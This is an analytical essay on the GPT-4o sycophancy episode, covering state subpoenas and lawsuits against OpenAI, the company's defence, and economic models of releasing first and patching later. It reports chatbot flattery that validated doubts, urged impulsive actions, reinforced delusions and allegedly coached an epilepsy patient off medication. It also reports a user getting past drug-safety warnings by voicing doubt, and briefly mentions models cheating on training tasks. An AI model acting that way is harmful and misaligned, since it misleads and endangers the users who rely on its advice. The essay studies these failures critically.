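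New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served the 42-state subpoena on OpenAI on 12 June, according to Tech Times. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that it covers sycophancy, user retention, advertising, health data and how ChatGPT treats children and older people. A subpoena is a demand for records and does not mean the states have found a violation. OpenAI said it would engage constructively with their offices.

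Eight states then sued in their own courts on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Reuters' *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) calls this the most significant coordinated state action against an AI company. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and encouraged dangerous behaviour. They want product changes, financial penalties and damages. They also want the court to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

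Arizona's claim is the most explicit about sycophancy. It accuses OpenAI of concealing features that make ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. The accusation will be hard to prove if "uniquely" means that competitors' models do not flatter, because Sharma and colleagues had found sycophancy in models from three companies by 2023. The state may have a better case that OpenAI failed to tell consumers about a fault it knew of.

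The states may also have less difficulty with causation than the families. The Raines have to connect ChatGPT's design to one death, whereas a consumer-protection case can depend on whether OpenAI misled the public. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that a similar approach won $942 million from Meta and that British Columbia had sued OpenAI in September.

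Texas has brought a similar case, and by 17 November California had sued too. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk.

### How the April update figures in the claims

The plaintiffs can use the April update as evidence of what OpenAI knew, even when that update did not cause the harm. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that Florida quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote this about the version it had just withdrawn, so it is not an admission about every version of GPT-4o. Altman's remark that the "last couple" of updates were too sycophantic is more useful to the plaintiffs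 because it covers the version OpenAI restored.

The value of this evidence depends on when the harm occurred. By the time of Wan's conversations in January 2026, OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that GPT-4o could be dangerously agreeable and disclosed that some of its expert testers had thought HH felt off before launch. Adam Raine died before OpenAI made either statement, so his parents need earlier evidence that it understood the risk.

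There is some evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger before the April update. OpenAI had warned against sycophancy in its Model Spec in February 2025, and its leaders received strange emails from users in March. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at the company, had tested its technology before ChatGPT existed and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance on suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. She told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her tests concerned a much older model, so they are better evidence that OpenAI knew of the general danger than that it knew of a particular defect in GPT-4o.

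Lawyers and journalists sometimes mention the update and a death together without claiming that the update caused the death. Lawdragon's *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026), a profile of the Raines' lawyer, notes that the rollback came less than three weeks after Adam's death. A reader could easily conclude that he had been talking to the version OpenAI withdrew.

Other claims about sycophancy do not depend on the April version. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, allege that he could get past GPT-4o's safety warnings about drugs by expressing doubt. Researchers had already measured how models give up correct answers when users object, and this would be a dangerous form of that fault. If the family can prove the allegation, they would not need to show that HH or its extravagant praise contributed.

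### OpenAI's defence

Publicly, OpenAI has mostly expressed sympathy, described its safeguards and said they are improving. On the day the Raines sued, it published a post about helping people in crisis, writing that its "top priority is making sure ChatGPT doesn’t make a hard moment worse", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). It also acknowledged in the post that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

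OpenAI's acknowledgement that its protections sometimes fail concedes a serious weakness, but the Raines allege that the company deliberately built a product to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI tracked how often users returned, which supports the family's account of its incentives. Its later training against sycophancy supports its claim that it was trying to reduce the danger, but cannot show what it intended when it launched GPT-4o. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can want people to use its product more without wanting to harm them.

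OpenAI told the eight states that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to parental controls, reminders to take breaks and protections for younger users. It also said it wanted rules for the entire AI industry. It told Texas that it had worked with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce risks, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. These measures are relevant to whether ChatGPT is safe now, but less so to people who used it before the measures existed.

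The company called Wan's death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said she had used an older version of ChatGPT that has since been discontinued. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that she died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Retiring the model may protect other people, but it does not resolve her parents' claim that OpenAI should have made it safer while she was using it.

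Her parents argue that OpenAI knew how to impose a firmer limit. They point out that its Model Spec does not let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, while its guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. OpenAI could reply that a blanket refusal would also deprive people of useful medical information, but it had not yet answered in court when the suit became public.

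## What releasing first and correcting later saved and cost

The lawsuits over GPT-4o concern who should pay when a chatbot harms someone. A company that pays for little of the harm has less reason to prevent it by testing before a release. OpenAI released HH without a test for sycophancy and corrected the fault afterwards, an approach known as ship-then-patch. The correction worked quickly for the crudest flattery but did much less about the milder flattery of GG, the version OpenAI restored.

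### The case for correcting after release

In its account of 2 May 2025, OpenAI conceded that "our evals won't catch everything". It said it tested extensively for known severe risks before launch, while real-world use helped it find subtler or newer problems, such as a change in tone. This approach is reasonable if subtle faults do little damage before someone notices them.

Testing for every fault in advance is also impossible. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimated that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release. He thought memory made the job harder, because the model's answers depend partly on what ChatGPT has stored about each user. He considered it almost impossible for OpenAI to invent test users who covered the whole range of normal use. He found it in some ways impressive that such failures did not happen more often,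 given how little AI companies know about their own models.

ChatGPT's users found the fault within about a day of the full release, and OpenAI could return to a working older version. Lambert estimated that the whole episode lasted about three and a half days and thought OpenAI had "handled the response very well". Willison compared OpenAI's second explanation to a good report on a service outage and called the new precautions sensible. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* treated the episode as a sign that alignment is iterative and still evolving.

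More testing also delays every update, including the good ones, and the essayist Rohit Krishnan worried that OpenAI was adding too much process. Lambert raised the possibility that HH was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, holding it back would have denied many people a better assistant to protect a smaller number. But OpenAI had to withdraw HH, so releasing it early gave users only a few days of whatever it did better.

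### What the quick repair missed

Users caught the problem with HH because its flattery was absurd. A model that praised mediocre plans, but not ridiculous ones, would have produced fewer screenshots worth sharing. GG was such a model. It had caused no comparable outcry before HH replaced it, and versions of GPT-4o remained the default for another 100 days after the rollback.

A milder fault can do more harm in total if it lasts longer. Suppose HH did 25 units of harm a day and GG did 2. HH would have done 100 units over four days, while GG would have done 200 over 100 days. Nobody has measured the real ratio, but the speed of the rollback doesn't measure the harm from a fault that never triggered one.

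Four former technology officials at US federal agencies also argued, in Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025), that OpenAI had released the update prematurely. They cited warnings that later models might flatter more skilfully and be harder to catch. They saw the release as part of a pattern, since OpenAI had launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and the model GPT-4.1 on 14 April without first publishing a safety report for either. Outsiders could therefore examine the testing only after people were using the products, though a late report does not prove that the testing was poor.

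The officials also doubted the fixes. When they published the brief on 30 July, OpenAI had not released technical details of the fixes or arranged independent verification. This criticism is now partly out of date, because OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 the following week, and Kirgis and colleagues later audited that model.

In its brief, Georgetown Law also asked the harder question of how OpenAI had told users that they had received answers which, by the company's own account, validated doubts and urged impulsive actions. A patch changes the model's future answers but doesn't help someone who has already left a partner or stopped a medicine on the old model's advice, and that person may never read a company blog post. OpenAI could have attached a short notice to conversations from those days, but its explanation of 2 May does not mention one.

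OpenAI does not appear to have replied to the brief publicly. The brief includes only a general statement that a spokeswoman gave the New York Times for an earlier article, saying the company was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce negative behaviour. The statement does not address the charge of premature release or the question of notice.

The disagreement over OpenAI's release policy depends largely on whether the company could have foreseen the fault. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Mowshowitz called sycophancy "not that hard to make a test for". He called the approval process "close to a five alarm fire" and thought OpenAI had only partly fixed the flaws in its approach to testing. He was glad that the company had explained itself, but he wanted it to promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, and he found no such promise.

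Lambert was more sympathetic and praised OpenAI's response, but he too thought the company had made its training more complex faster than it had improved the evaluations to match. He said it had taken a risk by training directly on user data without sufficient controls. The argument that no test catches everything is strong for a fault nobody expected, such as the later habit of mentioning goblins, but weak for sycophancy, which OpenAI's own rules forbade and Anthropic had tested for since 2022.

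Lambert reported that a surprising number of respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made the model flatter users on purpose and withdrew it only because of the reaction. He thought the flattery came from a simple error in training and evaluation. According to him, the people who train chatbots' behaviour at the leading companies were not thinking about user retention at all. That could be true even though return visits matter to those running ChatGPT, since different staff train the model and manage the product, and a company can test too little without having bad motives.

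### Why cheap repairs favour early release

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a software company that can release a product early with more bugs and invest in patching it afterwards. Most of the cost of a patch is in writing it, and sending it to another customer costs almost nothing.

A patch that costs $5 million to develop, for example, costs $5 per customer with a million customers and one cent per customer with 500 million. A carmaker that spends $50 repairing each car pays $50 million for a million cars and $25 billion for 500 million. Patching therefore gets cheaper per customer as a software company's market grows, which gives the company a reason to release a buggier product sooner. Arora and colleagues also found that early release and investment in patching are strategic complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile, so a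 company that has become good at repairs can launch earlier.

ChatGPT is an extreme case because OpenAI runs the model on its own machines, so users had nothing to install when it changed the system prompt or restored GG. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) examined this kind of hosted software. In the paper's model, a company that hosts its product does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and then fixing a smaller proportion of them than a company whose customers run the software themselves. This holds even though the hosting company bears a larger share of the costs of defects, and it also earns more. Restoring GG loosely fits this pattern, since OpenAI removed the flattery that people were complaining about and left the rest.

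Repairing a model can still be expensive. Mowshowitz, discussing models that learn to cheat on their training tasks, thought a developer who discovers the cheating late has to return to a version from before it began, which he acknowledged might be very costly. Returning to GG was easy only because it had been the default a few days earlier.

Early release is not necessarily bad for society. In the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best overall, probably because it collects only part of what customers gain from having the product sooner. *Patching the Cloud* similarly found that a hosting company may leave fewer defects after patching than is socially efficient. In the 2003 paper's model of two rival companies, the one with the more valuable product always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would.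 Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner and get better support afterwards.

OpenAI had rivals, so the theory helps explain why it would want to move fast, but it is less useful as a defence of HH. Early release benefits customers most when they would otherwise have nothing, and ChatGPT's users already had a working GPT-4o. A company also has a commercial reason to fix an ordinary bug because it annoys users, whereas users in the A/B test had preferred HH.

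### Repair and the soft budget constraint

A second economic theory concerns the effects of expecting a rescue. The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that state-owned firms in socialist economies paid little attention to profit because they could count on the government to cover their losses. He called this a soft budget constraint. In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995), Dewatripont and Maskin showed that the same problem can arise without any political motive, because a rescue can be the sensible choice once the original money has been spent.

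In their model, an entrepreneur asks a bank for one unit of capital. A good project pays off after one period. A poor one needs a second unit and a second period, and the bank cannot tell them apart at the start. Suppose a finished poor project returns 1.5 to the bank. The bank loses its whole unit if it stops after the first period, but only 0.5 if it lends again, because it gets back 1.5 of the 2 it has lent. So it lends again, even though it would never have funded the project had it known it was poor. Entrepreneurs with poor projects foresee this and apply anyway, because they benefit personally from finishing. A credible threat to stop lending after the first period would deter them, but they know the bank would not carry it out.

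Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to spread capital among several banks. If the first bank has nothing left to lend, it must bring in another and share the return. It then has less reason to supervise the project closely, so the project is worth less. If the expected return falls to 0.9, a second loan of 1 no longer makes sense, and the threat to refuse it becomes credible. But banks may also refuse to support good projects that are slow to pay off.

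Kornai's theory fits HH badly. Applied to software, it suggests that a team may take less care before a launch if it expects colleagues to rescue it afterwards. But the firms Kornai described passed their losses to the state, whereas OpenAI repaired its own product and its own reputation suffered. The theory's remedy does not carry over either, because a company that tried to encourage caution by making rollbacks harder would leave users with the faulty model for longer.

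The decision to keep GG is a closer match. By the end of April, OpenAI knew that GG was too flattering, but withdrawing it would have sacrificed improvements the company had already paid for. Keeping it therefore looked better then than it might have before the March release. The match is still imperfect, because OpenAI was both the bank and the entrepreneur. Users absorbed losses on its behalf, most of them unknowingly.

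### A calculation of who gains from testing

The effect of leaving losses with users is easier to see in a calculation with invented numbers. Suppose that a test for sycophancy would delay an update at a cost of 2. The update has a 0.1 probability of containing a serious fault, and the test catches 80% of such faults. A fault that reaches the public costs the company 5 to repair and does 100 of harm to users. The company bears only a share s of that harm, through lost customers, damages or a worse reputation. Its expected saving from the test, before subtracting the cost of the delay, is

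saving = 0.1 × 0.8 × (5 + 100 × s)

The company will test if the saving is greater than 2. For simplicity, this assumes that engineers can fix a fault found before launch at no extra cost.

| Share of harm the company bears | Expected cost of releasing at once | Expected cost of testing first | Saving from the test, before the cost of delay | The company's cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | Release |
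| 20% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | Either |
| 30% | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | Test |
| 100% (all harm counted) | 10.5 | 4.1 | 8.4 | Test |

If the company counts only 5% of the harm, it gains 1.2 by skipping the test, while the company and its users together lose 6.4. A better test would not change its decision, because even one that caught every fault would reduce its losses by only 1. If the company had to count all the harm, even a test that caught one fault in five would be worth the delay. This matters for sycophancy because nobody has a perfect test, and a company could otherwise use that as a reason not to test for it at all.

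The same formula shows when it is reasonable to release first and patch later. If a quick rollback limits the harm to 20 instead of 100, the test saves exactly 2 with all harm counted, and testing and releasing are equally good choices. A fast repair is therefore a substitute for testing, provided that someone notices the fault quickly. The calculation also accounts for Krishnan's worry. If the probability of a fault is 0.02 instead of 0.1, the test saves less than 1.7 even with all harm counted, and the delay is not worthwhile. A company that added a separate test for every unlikely fault would waste a lot of time. But sycophancy was not an unlikely fault, because OpenAI had just begun to reward the model for pleasing users.

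OpenAI could also have chosen something between a long delay and a release to everyone. If it had given HH to one user in 20 for the first few days, a fault found in that time might have done about a twentieth of the harm. Fewer users would have complained, so staff would have had to read a sample of the answers themselves. The A/B test was already a small release of this kind, but OpenAI judged it by clicks and usage.

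### What reputation and liability change

Bad publicity raises the share of harm that a company bears. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call the HH episode "an embarrassing reputational stumble", and it was serious enough that OpenAI dropped everything to repair the model. But a company's reputation suffers from what people notice and dislike, which may be quite different from what harms them. Much of the ridicule was about a soggy cereal cafe. GG attracted far less ridicule, and in August OpenAI faced more public anger for removing GPT-4o than it had for keeping it. A company could even benefit from a fault that users enjoy, since they may come back more often.

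Some of the reputational damage also falls on other companies. Lambert thought OpenAI, with the most users, was the company most able to worsen the public's general distrust of AI. That distrust would also hurt competitors, and OpenAI has no commercial reason to consider their losses.

Legal liability can make a company pay for harm that gets no publicity. In the worked example, suppose publicity makes the company bear 5% of the harm. If it expects courts to make it pay for another 10%, it bears 15% and still releases without the test. If it expects them to make it pay for another 25%, it bears 30% and waits. Liability affects this decision only if the company expects it before the launch. The Raines did not sue until August 2025, so in April OpenAI would have had to anticipate claims like theirs.

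OpenAI can expect to pay only a small share of the cost of the harm, because the families have difficulty proving causation and someone who made a bad business decision because of flattery may never think of suing. But if courts made OpenAI pay for crises that would have happened anyway, its share could exceed 100%, and it might withhold updates that would have done more good than harm.

*The effect of liability and patch release on software security* compared liability with patching as ways to protect customers of a software monopolist. It found that how losses vary between customers is a key factor in whether liability works. Patching could help whatever the losses were like, as long as its costs were low for the customers or the vendor. That seems to favour patching for ChatGPT, whose users pay nothing for it, but a patch may come too late to prevent harm from sycophancy. A sycophantic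 answer may do damage as soon as someone acts on it, whereas a security patch can arrive before an attacker uses the flaw. For that kind of harm, a company has to find the fault before release, or at least warn the people who have already received the advice.
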